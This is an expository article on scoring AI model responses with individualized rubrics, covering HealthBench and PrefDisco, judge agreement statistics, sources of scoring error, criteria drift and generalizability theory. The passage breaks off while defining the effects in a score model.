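# Measuring whether AI models meet individual criteria when every prompt has its own rubric

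## Rubrics written for a single prompt or user

Language models now do much of their work on tasks that have no answer key. An evaluator can compare a multiple-choice answer with the correct option or run a program against its tests, but a reply to a worried patient can be good or bad in many ways. One way to score such responses is to write a rubric, a list of what a good response should contain, and then check each response against it. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the practice to educational measurement, where rubrics turn a marker's unspoken sense of quality into explicit statements that other markers can apply consistently.

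Each statement in a rubric, such as "Advises the patient to seek emergency care", is a criterion. The rubric author, who may be a person or a model, gives each criterion a weight based on how much it matters. A judge, also a person or a model, then gives a response a verdict on each criterion. Many verdicts are either "met" or "not met", but a judge can also rate a criterion on a scale. The compliance score is the weighted share of the criteria that the response meets. If a rubric has three criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1, and a response meets the first and the last, it scores 4/6, or about 0.67. A criterion that describes a fault can have a negative weight, so that a response with that fault loses points.

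Some evaluations use one rubric for every prompt, while others use a separate rubric for each. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) use both in *Autorubric*, a software framework for rubric-based grading. Their own dataset, CHARM-100, has 100 chatbot conversations, all graded on the same six criteria, such as factual accuracy and naturalness. They also run ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research. Experts wrote a separate rubric for each question, with 931 criteria in all. A criterion that names the core finding on one of these questions is useless for the other 64. Educators have long distinguished general rubrics, which serve many tasks, from task-specific ones, and *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) takes this distinction from the education researcher Susan Brookhart.

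If two people send the same question but want different things from the answer, an evaluator can write a separate rubric for each of them. The term "individualized rubric" covers both rubrics written for one prompt and those written for one user with one prompt.

### HealthBench: a rubric for every conversation

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, and much of the later work on individualized rubrics uses its data. It has 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a user's message for the model under test to answer. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with a similar design, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics. They produced 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. The judge is a language model, GPT-4.1, which HealthBench's designers checked against physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) counts 34 "consensus"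 criteria that recur across conversations, and 3,671 conversations include at least one of them.

Every criterion has a point value between −10 and +10. Positive points reward something the response should do, and negative points penalize something it should avoid. For a negative criterion, "met" is bad news, because it means that the fault is present. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the official scoring formula. For conversation *i*, let $w_{ij}$ be the points of criterion *j*, and let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The score of the response is

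$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\, z_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\, w_{ij}>0} w_{ij}}$$

The numerator is the total points the response earned, including penalties. The denominator is the maximum it could have earned, so a perfect response scores 1 regardless of the rubric's length. The benchmark score is the mean of $s_i$ over all conversations, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Individual scores are not clipped, so a single response can score below zero.

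*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a response that scored below zero. A clinician writes that a patient with hemophilia has a joint bleed that will not stop and falling blood pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician in the first two sentences to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It subtracts 10 points if the response fails to direct the user to emergency help. The response mentioned fluids but gave no dose and never told the clinician to call for help. It earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, a score of −0.12.

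The physician who wrote the rubric counted the call for help twice, once as a reward for including it and once as a penalty for omitting it. If the response had opened with that instruction and changed nothing else, it would have earned 17 points and scored 0.68. Omitting it therefore lowered the score by 0.80. The same omission would have lowered the score much less if another physician had written the rubric and listed the call for help only once.

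The clipping step is easy to get wrong. Ravichandran and colleagues, who were testing their own company's product, give code that clips each response before averaging, which would turn the −0.12 into a zero. If a second response scored 0.50, their code would give a mean of 0.25, while the official order, averaging before clipping, would give 0.19. The difference matters most for weak models. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, a substantial proportion of the responses from small Llama models scored zero or less. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the same official order for a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional.

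### PrefDisco: a rubric for every user and prompt

HealthBench's physicians wrote each rubric for a conversation, without considering a particular reader's tastes. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tailored its criteria to the user as well as the problem. It took 100 problems from each of ten existing benchmarks, which range from competition mathematics to medical exams and social reasoning, and paired every problem with ten simulated users. Language models invented these users, giving each an age, an occupation, hobbies, a personality and areas of expertise. For each of the 10,000 pairings, language models also chose which attributes of an explanation would matter to that user on that problem, such as its use of analogies or its technical vocabulary. Each attribute had a value for what the user wanted and a weight for how much the user cared about it.

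The rubric turns every attribute into one criterion with levels from 1 to 5. The rubric author writes the level descriptions around the user's preferred value, so level 5 always means a close match to that user's preference. Li and colleagues give the example of a user whose preference for complex terminology is 2 out of 5. For this user, level 5 describes a response in plain words, level 3 one that occasionally uses an unnecessary technical term, and level 1 one full of jargon. For a specialist who prefers dense terminology, level 5 would call for the technical terms. A low score can also cover misses in either direction. In the template for a user with a middling command of linear algebra, level 1 covers explanations that are far too advanced for that user and ones that are far too basic.

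The judge, GPT-4.1, sees the finished descriptions and picks a level for each criterion. The alignment score of response *r* is the weighted average of those levels,

$$\text{PrefAlign}(r) = \sum_j w_j\, g_j(r, v_j)$$

where $v_j$ is the user's preferred value on attribute *j*, $g_j$ is the level that the judge assigns, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. Whether the answer is correct is a separate measurement.

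One of the simulated users is a 70-year-old floral designer from Hanoi, paired with a word problem about how many students at a party like to dance. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the right answer, 252, in numbered algebraic steps. Her rubric had 23 criteria. The response reached level 5 on criteria that made up 29% of the weight, including depth of explanation and step-by-step structure. It reached only level 1 on criteria that made up another 38%, because it had no diagram, story or comparison with gardening. Its total score was 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint.

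Some rubrics separate user-specific criteria from the rest. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone for a user, separately scores action-completion criteria, which cover the steps any user would need, and personalization criteria, which cover the choices that depend on the user.

### One response, two scores

A small invented case shows the arithmetic. The prompt is "Why does bread dough rise?" and the response runs as follows: "Yeast ferments sugars in the dough and releases carbon dioxide. The gluten network traps the gas, so the dough expands. In a warm kitchen this takes about an hour and a half." One user is a first-time baker who likes plain words, analogies and short answers. The other is a food-science student who likes technical terms, dislikes analogies and wants the full mechanism. A judge might assign these levels:

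| Attribute | Baker prefers | Weight | Level | Student prefers | Weight | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | Plain words | 0.5 | 3 | Technical terms | 0.5 | 5 |
| Analogies | At least one | 0.3 | 1 | None | 0.2 | 5 |
| Detail | A short answer | 0.2 | 5 | The full mechanism | 0.3 | 3 |

The same response scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.8 on the baker's rubric and 0.5 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 3 = 4.4 on the student's, though both users might agree that it is accurate. Most of the gap comes from the level descriptions. If the baker's rubric used the student's weights but kept its own level descriptions, the score would rise only to 3.2.

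### What individualized rubrics gain, and what they confuse

Evaluators take on this extra work because shared criteria often fail to distinguish between responses. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested this on HealthBench data. Judge models from the Qwen family compared good and bad responses in pairs under four conditions: no rubric, five broad criteria for every prompt, 37 criteria shared across many prompts, or the physicians' rubric for that prompt. The judges picked the good response most often with the prompt's own rubric. With the coarser criteria, they tended to mark both responses as satisfactory, which produced many ties.

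But the design of the test favors that result. The good responses came from physicians, while Dhole and Agichtein made the bad ones by having a model answer each prompt while following rubrics for other, randomly chosen prompts. Such a response may well look accurate and complete in general terms but miss what its own prompt requires, which a rubric written for that prompt is well suited to detect. Comparing two bad answers that both address the same question would be a harder test.

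Another reason to write a rubric for a single prompt is that judging the response may take expertise. In medicine or law, a general criterion such as "is accurate" relies on the judge to know what accuracy requires. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) cites benchmarks in such fields that give each example its own expert-written criteria. On rubrics written for a single user, Li and colleagues argue that even one person's wishes change with the situation. For example, someone may want precise terminology while studying for a medical exam but none in an emergency.

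A low score no longer has an obvious cause. The model may have scored 2.8 with the baker because it writes in jargon whatever the reader's level, or because the prompt is difficult, since the rising of dough is hard to explain without mentioning gluten. The rubric author may have given analogies more weight than this baker would. The judge may also have been strict about "ferments", and a more lenient one would have assigned level 4 for terminology, raising the score to 3.3.

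These effects can be large. On ResearcherBench, Rao and Callison-Burch scored the same responses with the same rubrics and changed only the judge. OpenAI's DeepResearch, a system that searches the literature and writes reports, scored 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash. Both judges still ranked the three tested systems in the same order. Changing the rubric adds another problem, because two rubrics may cover different requirements. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) therefore limits comparisons of raw scores to solutions scored with the same rubric.

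### Measuring spread and agreement

Evaluators need a few standard statistics to separate these causes. Variance measures how far a set of numbers spreads around its mean, and is calculated as the average squared distance from the mean. Scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.06. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement, divides the variance of scores among its sources, such as models, prompts and judges.

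Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, not their size. Neither detects a constant difference in severity. If one judge always gives 0.15 less than another, their scores still correlate perfectly. On ResearcherBench, the rank correlation between the two judges' scores for individual questions ranged from 0.54 to 0.82, depending on the system.

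For single verdicts, the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of verdicts on which two judges agree. It can overstate how consistent they are, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two judges each give verdicts on the same 100 cases. Both say "met" in 70 cases and both say "not met" in 10. In the other 20 they disagree, with each judge saying "met" in 10. Raw agreement is 80%. But each judge says "met" 80% of the time, so two judges who chose verdicts at random in those proportions would agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases.

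Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was available beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and negative values mean less. If the same judges had each said "met" half the time and still agreed on 80% of verdicts, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. Kappa therefore depends on how common each verdict is, and there is no single value above which agreement counts as good. The two judges on ResearcherBench agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53.

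Macro F1 measures how well one judge reproduces the verdicts of another, which is treated as the reference. For "met", the F1 score is twice the number of criteria that both judges mark "met", divided by the sum of the two judges' "met" counts. In the example that is 140/160, or 0.875. For "not met" it is 20/40, or 0.5. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, here 0.69. Because both verdicts count equally, a judge cannot score well by favoring the more common one. In this example, a judge that marked every criterion "met" would reach 80% raw agreement with the reference, but its kappa would be 0 and its macro F1 would be 0.44.

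## What a rubric score is meant to estimate

A rubric score is meant to estimate a response's true score, the score it would get from complete criteria and correct verdicts. Evaluators need this definition to check whether a rubric measures the right thing, because high agreement between judges shows only that they apply the rubric consistently.

One precise definition comes from software engineering. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Matej Gerek and colleagues at Faros AI score patches, which are proposed code changes. Each task consists of a problem statement, such as a bug report, and the code from before the problem was fixed. One model explores the code and writes a rubric, and a second model uses the rubric to judge each patch without running any code.

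For every task, Gerek and colleagues define a requirement population. It contains every property that the task demands of a patch and that a reader can check from the problem statement and the patch alone. Each requirement has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have), and the correct weights are those that a maintainer familiar with the code would set. Nobody ever lists this population in full. Call it $Q$, let $w_k$ be the weight of requirement *k*, and let $m_k(p)$ be 1 if patch *p* really meets that requirement and 0 if not. The true score is then

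$$S^*(p) = \frac{\sum_{k \in Q} w_k\, m_k(p)}{\sum_{k \in Q} w_k}$$

A rubric is a finite sample from $Q$, and the compliance score estimates $S^*$. A score of 0.8 means the patch meets an estimated 80% of the sampled requirements, by weight. It does not mean that the patch has an 80% chance of passing its tests, or that 80% of the work is done. One patch in the data scored 0.943 even though a malformed line stopped the code from loading.

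A rubric's criteria are a sample, but not a random one. The author writes down the requirements that come to mind, so one that is easy to overlook may be missing from a rubric of 40 criteria as well as from one of 10. A longer rubric therefore may not give a more accurate result, as a pollster could expect from drawing more names at random.

### Wrong criteria and wrong verdicts

The compliance score can differ from $S^*$ because of item-sampling error, rating error, or both. Item-sampling error is the mismatch between the rubric and the requirement population. It arises when the rubric's author leaves out a requirement, adds something the task does not require, or sets the wrong weights. Rating error arises when the judge is wrong about whether the response meets a criterion.

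Suppose a task has ten equally weighted requirements and a patch meets seven, so $S^*$ is 0.7. The author writes five criteria. Four are real requirements, all of which the patch meets. The fifth demands a particular function name that the task never mentions, and the patch uses another. Correct verdicts would give a score of 4/5, or 0.8. But the judge misreads the code and marks one of the four real requirements "not met", so the reported score is 0.6. The total error is

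$$0.6 - 0.7 = \underbrace{(0.8 - 0.7)}_{\text{item sampling}} + \underbrace{(0.6 - 0.8)}_{\text{rating}}$$

The two errors partly cancel. In another case they might cancel completely, and the score would be right even though both the rubric and the judge were wrong.

Both errors occur in practice. One task concerned the default permissions for uploaded files in Django, a web framework. Four patches made the same effective change and nothing else, yet three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24 on the same rubric, so the judge must have given some wrong verdicts.

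Another Django task was to stop a default sort order from affecting how a database query groups its results. One patch also removed the effect of sort orders that a programmer had requested explicitly. The official tests did not detect this fault, but the rubric had a criterion for it. Even so, the patch's score of 0.083, against 0.958 for the official fix, was probably too low. Most of the gap came from other criteria. Some of these required the official fix's method, and on others the judge marked behavior as missing when the patch had preserved it.

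These errors require different checks. Repeated judging can expose inconsistent verdicts, and an expert reviewing a rubric can spot criteria that do not belong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists typical defects, such as requiring one software library when several would work. Omissions are harder to find, because an expert who reads only the existing criteria may not notice what is missing. Gerek and colleagues conclude that experts would have to list the requirements independently and compare their list with the rubric. They have not done this, so nobody knows how often their rubrics omit something. They did find that rewriting a rubric changed scores much more than repeating the judging.

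### Three targets for a user's rubric

A bug report and a codebase determine much of what a patch must do. A rubric written for a user needs a different requirement population, consisting of every property that this user would want in a response to this prompt, weighted by how much each one matters to them. "Would want" could mean what the user asked for, what they would ask for after thinking it over, or what pleases them when they read the response. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel drew similar distinctions for AI in general, between a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences and interests.

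If the target is compliance with stated criteria, the population contains only what the user expressed, in the prompt or elsewhere, interpreted sensibly. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who asks for "a word that means happy" but may well want several to choose from.

If the target is reflective endorsement, the population contains the requirements the user would accept after learning the relevant facts and thinking them through. This is close to Gabriel's informed preferences. It can include requirements the user never mentioned and leave out stated ones that rested on a mistake. One reason to prefer this target, given in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), is that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a stated preference is only a proxy for those. Endorsement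 still differs from what is good for the user, since a rational and well-informed person can want something harmful. HealthBench's physicians wrote many criteria that a patient could not have stated, so their rubrics fit endorsement or the patient's interests better than they fit the patient's stated criteria.

Satisfaction is a person's own judgment of the whole response after reading it, not the share of requirements met. A compliance score might predict satisfaction well or badly, but even a complete rubric with perfect verdicts would not measure it directly. What people say they value can also be a poor guide. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that the stated priorities of 1,396 people revealed little about which concrete features of responses they rewarded in their ratings.

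### Where the targets come apart

Suppose someone asks, "In one sentence, how do I clean moldy grout with bleach?" The first response is "Apply diluted bleach, wait ten minutes, then scrub and rinse." The second adds a sentence warning the user to open a window and never to mix bleach with vinegar or ammonia, because the fumes are toxic. A rubric for the stated criteria might give 3 points for a workable method and 3 for keeping to one sentence. The first response scores 1 and the second 0.5. A rubric for what the user would endorse might give 3 points for the method, 3 for the warning and 1 for brevity. The first response then scores 4/7, or 0.57, and the second 6/7, or 0.86, so the ranking reverses. Either response could satisfy the user more, since someone who has cleaned with bleach for years may find the warning tiresome.

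Few people would want every possible caveat, so an evaluator who aims at endorsement needs a rule for which ones count. *Beyond Omission* (2026), which tests models in Bengali and English, classes a piece of information as critical if leaving it out of an otherwise adequate answer would by itself create a credible safety risk, defeat the task or distort the conclusion. Of its 743 required pieces of information, 348 are critical. The warning about fumes would probably be critical, but advice to wear old clothes would not. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* gives more weight to the user's instructions. It counts penalizing a reasonable caveat as a defect unless the prompt itself imposes the restriction, as the one-sentence limit does here.

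Suppose a user asks a model to make a script run faster and does not add that it must still give the same results. A response that speeds up the script by rounding the numbers meets the only stated criterion, but the user would surely agree that the results should stay the same. How satisfied they are depends on when someone asks, because they may be delighted until they notice the wrong figures. Anthropic calls such unstated standards "background desiderata" and points out that a user might not mention them even if asked to spell out their goals.

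Rubric authors leave out obvious requirements too, sometimes on purpose. The instructions in *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating rubrics, exclude correct grammar and spelling because all good answers should have them. This does no harm if every model tested spells correctly, but models don't reliably meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and found that models often met unstated requirements, though inconsistently, and that model updates were more likely to break them than stated ones. Listing every obvious requirement also causes a problem, because if all responses meet 20 easy criteria, all scores move toward 1 and the differences between models shrink.

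Conflicting criteria cause a different problem. Suppose a student asks for all the causes of the First World War in under 30 words, and the rubric gives 3 points for completeness and 2 for length. No response can earn both, so the best possible score is 0.6. A rubric author who introduced the contradiction by mistake should fix it, but if it comes from the user, deleting one criterion would misrepresent what they asked for. Under endorsement, the evaluator has to work out how the student would resolve the conflict. A student who wants a flashcard might accept the most important causes that fit, and a rubric with that criterion would make a score of 1 possible. The most satisfying response for the student might point out the conflict and ask which criterion matters more, even though it would meet neither.

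### The argument that there is no fixed target

So far, the user has had definite criteria, even if nobody had written them all down. One argument denies this:

1. People revise their criteria when they see what models produce.
2. These revisions change what people want, and do more than improve the wording.
3. The changes depend on which outputs people happen to see, and they have no natural end.
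4. A score can estimate something only if that thing stays fixed.

If this argument is right, a score on a user's criteria has nothing to estimate. The problem is most serious for reflective endorsement, because what a user would accept on reflection would depend on what they had read first. It is less serious for stated criteria, since an evaluator can at least record what someone said.

The evidence that people revise their criteria is good, though it comes from small studies. Shankar and colleagues (2024) named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* They gave nine practitioners a tool for writing criteria and grading outputs. In the main task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to extract up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade some before they could work out what their criteria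 were. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants, for example, first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of them were.

People who revise a rubric after seeing it applied may not have changed what they want. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets users write a rubric, see a model apply it to a piece of writing, and then edit the rubric. Six people went through the whole process and averaged 1.9 rounds of revision before they were satisfied. One noticed that the model was correcting grammar under the criterion "Organization" and narrowed the criterion to structure. That person may have wanted the same thing all along and only worded it better. Relaxing "every"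 to "most" looks more like a change of standard. The study doesn't establish how common each kind of revision is, and its two larger experiments, with 48 and 36 people, tested the tool's feedback rather than drift in what users want.

People who seem to form new preferences may be discovering ones they already had. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater that they imagined buying. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature. When people asked for examples, they could then state a preference 85% of the time. The study's model of users assumes that each shopper has a fixed target item from the start and gradually learns what it is like, which would make drift progress toward that target. But the experiment did not test whether other examples would have led the same people to other preferences.

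*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people often assemble preferences on the spot, and that how they are asked helps shape those preferences. It cites Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people favor a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. If people's criteria for responses are as sensitive to presentation, at least some of the drift in those criteria reflects how the question was presented, not only people discovering what they already wanted.

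The outputs seem to influence how people's criteria change. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts and ordinary users to write criteria for questions about nutrition and mathematics teaching, first from the prompt alone and then after reading an output. The nutrition experts wrote no criteria about visual formatting beforehand and an average of 1.4 afterward. Their criteria about asking the user follow-up questions fell from an average of 2.6 to 0.6. Experts, ordinary users and models all began to write criteria that matched features of the output. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is genuine drift or overfitting, in which people tailor their standards to one text.

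It is unclear whether people's criteria ever settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped their participants, because the criteria were adapting to the model's behavior. The six people in the iRULER study stopped after about two rounds, which is some evidence that criteria don't keep changing forever. But fatigue may have contributed, since their sessions lasted about 45 minutes and one participant complained of having to judge the rubric and the text at the same time.

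### Fixing the rubric at a stated time

The weakest premise is the last one. A quantity can be estimated even if it changes over time. An opinion poll can measure how people intend to vote on a given day, even though many will change their minds. Similarly, an evaluator can define the requirement population for one user, prompt, purpose and date. The criteria then have to stay fixed only while the evaluator scores the responses.

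The criteria should also not depend on the responses being tested. If someone relaxes a criterion because a model keeps failing it, and then scores that model with the new version, the model's failures have helped set the standard it is judged by. Some evaluators prevent this by writing the rubric first. *Beyond Omission* finished its rubrics before any response existed, and *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) requires evaluators to separate mandatory safety requirements from optional caveats before they see the responses. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria from the prompt alone and review outputs later if there is time.

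If users do not yet know what they want, an evaluator could let them practice on outputs from models outside the test and revise their criteria before the rubric is fixed. One practitioner in Shankar and colleagues' study wished the tool had made everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Practice outputs can still influence people's criteria, but this happens before the test, so the same standard applies to every model.

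A fixed rubric cannot penalize failures that neither the user nor the rubric author anticipated, which is a particular concern when a new model makes new mistakes. It also applies criteria that users may have abandoned. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades. An evaluator can ask users to revise their rubrics after reading the responses, then score the same responses again with the revised version. The change in scores shows how much the results depend on when users wrote the criteria. With either version, the evaluator still has to ask users separately whether they are satisfied.

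## Dividing score variance among models, prompts, rubrics and judges

Even when every prompt has a fixed rubric, a different model might rank first if the evaluation used other reasonable prompts, rubric authors and judges. Generalizability theory provides a way to estimate how much each of these choices affects the scores. Educational researchers developed it for tests of students, where scores also depend on the choice of tasks and raters.

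### A science test with five tasks and three raters

In 1989–90, California ran a voluntary science assessment in which students moved between five stations, spending about 15 minutes at each. They worked out which materials conduct electricity, classified leaves, identified a rock, measured properties of water and investigated why fish were dying in a lake. Three raters then scored every student's written answers to every task from 0 to 4, with a rubric written by teams of teachers. Robert Brennan, in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, divides the variance of these scores into seven parts:

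| Source | Variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.298 | Some students do better overall |
| Tasks | 0.092 | Some tasks are harder |
| Raters | 0.003 | Some raters are stricter |
| Student by task | 0.493 | Different students do well on different tasks |
| Student by rater | 0.000 | Raters favor different students |
| Task by rater | 0.002 | Raters are strict on different tasks |
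| Remainder | 0.148 | The three-way combination and everything unexplained |

Each part of the score variance is called a variance component. Differences in students' overall ability make up 29% of the total, while the student-by-task component makes up 48%, so a student who did better than the class at identifying rocks could easily fall behind on the task about dying fish. The choice of rater had little effect on the scores.

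Brennan reports the same pattern in almost all published tests of this kind, and suggests that the raters were consistent because they had clear rubrics and good training. But studies from 1912 and 1913, before such rubrics and training were common, found that graders disagreed widely on school essays and geometry answers. The California data can't show how much a different rubric would have changed the scores, because all three raters used the same rubric for each task.

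### Facets, effects and interactions

In generalizability theory, the students are the objects of measurement, and tasks and raters are facets, which are sources of variation in scores other than the thing being measured. A student's universe score is the average score that student would get over all the tasks and raters the tester would accept. It corresponds to the true score in classical test theory, which adds a single error term to the true score without separating the sources of that error. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, credits the full theory to a 1972 book by Lee Cronbach and three colleagues, who divided that error among its sources.

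The tester has to decide which tasks and raters are acceptable. In *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, Brennan imagines a researcher who would let any college instructor with a PhD in English rate essays, and a colleague who would want high-school teachers. Both choices are legitimate, but they define different universe scores. Someone who evaluates models on medical prompts must similarly decide who can write the rubrics, for example specialists, family doctors or language models.

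A small invented example shows how to calculate the components when the objects of measurement are models and the only facet is prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Model A averages 0.2 above the overall mean of 0.5, and scores on Prompt 3 average 0.2 below it. If only these two effects mattered, Model A would score 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.5 on Prompt 3, but it scores 0.6. The extra 0.1 is an interaction, meaning the effect of the prompt depends on the model. Six of the nine cells have an interaction of +0.1 or −0.1, and the other three have none.

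The squared interactions add up to 0.06. Dividing by (3 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 4, the standard correction for a sample of this size, gives a model-by-prompt component of 0.015. The variance of the three model means, corrected in the same way, is 0.08/2 = 0.04. Some of that spread comes from which three prompts the evaluator happened to use. The interaction adds 0.015/3 = 0.005 to the variance of the means, so the estimated variance of the models' universe scores is 0.04 − 0.005 = 0.035.

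Three models are far too few for a reliable estimate, though the calculation is the same with thirty. With so little data, an estimated variance component can be negative, and when that happens analysts usually replace it with zero.

The model-by-prompt component here also combines a model's consistent ability on a particular prompt with luck in a single response. Model A's high score on Prompt 3 could reflect either. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter that applies the theory to AI models, explains that only repeated trials of the same model on the same prompt can separate the two.

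### From components to a planned test

A generalizability study, or G study, estimates the variance components. A decision study, or D study, then uses them to predict how much error a planned test would have with a given number of tasks and raters. It divides each component by the number of conditions that the test averages over, so the student-by-task component is divided by the number of tasks, and the remainder by the number of tasks times the number of raters.

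Which components count as error depends on how the tester will use the scores. Relative error affects comparisons between students. It includes only components that combine students with at least one facet, because a hard task or a strict rater lowers everyone's score alike. For the California test, with five tasks and three raters, it is

$$\frac{0.493}{5} + \frac{0.000}{3} + \frac{0.148}{5 \times 3} = 0.108$$

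Absolute error affects the level of a score, as when a student must reach 2.5 to pass. A hard task can make a student fail, so the tester adds the task, rater and task-by-rater components, each divided in the same way, which raises the total to 0.128. Its square root, 0.36, is the typical distance between a student's observed score and universe score, on a scale from 0 to 4.

The generalizability coefficient compares the relative error with the differences that the test is trying to detect:

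$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{\text{universe-score variance}}{\text{universe-score variance} + \text{relative error variance}} = \frac{0.298}{0.298 + 0.108} = 0.73$$

It runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the expected correlation between students' scores on this test and their scores on another with new tasks and new raters. Brennan finds that ten tasks with one rater would raise it to 0.82. The test would then be more reliable with ten ratings per student instead of fifteen, but students would have to do twice as many tasks.

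The same components show why agreement between raters is a poor measure of a test's quality. By Brennan's formula, the scores of two raters who mark the same single task would have a correlation of about 0.84. But the generalizability coefficient for one task and one rater is only 0.298/0.939, or 0.32. The raters agree about how well each student did on that task, but a student's performance on one task is a weak predictor of performance on others. The correlation is higher because both raters mark the same task, so the large student-by-task component counts as a real difference between students.

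Statisticians call a facet fixed when the tester wants conclusions about only the conditions tested, and random when those conditions stand in for a larger set. Fixing a facet moves its interaction with students from the error variance to the universe-score variance, which raises the coefficient without any new data. In an invented writing test that Brennan uses, with three essay prompts and two raters, fixing the prompts raises the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88. The higher figure is correct for someone who cares only about those three prompts.

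Narrowing the tasks has a similar effect. If a tester made all the tasks nearly identical, students' results would become more consistent, but the scores would describe a much narrower skill. An evaluator of AI models may likewise be tempted to raise the coefficient by choosing similar prompts.

### Crossed and nested designs

Two facets are crossed if every condition of one appears with every condition of the other. The California test crossed students, tasks and raters, because every student did all five tasks and every rater marked all the answers. One facet is nested in another if each condition of the second has its own separate set of conditions from the first. *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of teaching slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education, mentions a study in which tasks were nested in teachers, because raters assessed each teacher on tasks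 unique to that teacher.

Nesting makes it impossible to estimate some components separately. If every teacher has different tasks, a low score could mean that the tasks were hard for everyone or that this teacher was weak at them. The task component and the teacher-by-task component merge into one:

$$\sigma^2(\text{tasks within teachers}) = \sigma^2(\text{task}) + \sigma^2(\text{teacher by task})$$

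Task difficulty now counts as relative error because it no longer affects all teachers equally. Giving every object of measurement the same tasks is therefore at least as good for comparisons as giving each its own, and usually better.

But nesting one facet inside another can reduce error. In the writing test, the same two raters mark all three essays. If each essay had its own pair of raters, the coefficient would rise from 0.74 to 0.76. The test would then involve six raters instead of two, so one rater's preference for certain students would count for less.

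### A score model for individualized rubrics

An evaluation with individualized rubrics has at least three facets. The models are the objects of measurement, and the facets are prompts, rubric authors and judges. Let $X_{mpaj}$ be the compliance score of model *m* on prompt *p*, with the rubric that author *a* wrote for that prompt and verdicts from judge *j*. In a fully crossed design, where every author writes a rubric for every prompt and every judge applies all of them, the score is the sum of an overall mean $\mu$ and 15 effects:

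$$
\begin{aligned}
X_{mpaj} = \mu + \nu_m
&+ \underbrace{\nu_p + \nu_a + \nu_j + \nu_{pa} + \nu_{pj} + \nu_{aj} + \nu_{paj}}_{\text{the same for every model}} \\
&+ \underbrace{\nu_{mp} + \nu_{ma} + \nu_{mj} + \nu_{mpa} + \nu_{mpj} + \nu_{maj} + \nu_{mpaj}}_{\text{different for each model}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The effect $\nu_m$ is how far the model's universe score lies above or below the average model. Three of the other effects describe the rubric:

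- $\nu_{pa}$ is the strictness of the author's rubric for this prompt, beyond the difficulty of the prompt and the author's usual strictness.
- $\nu_{ma}$ is the author's tilt, a tendency to favor a model across all prompts. An author who always rewards numbered steps tilts toward models that write in numbered steps.
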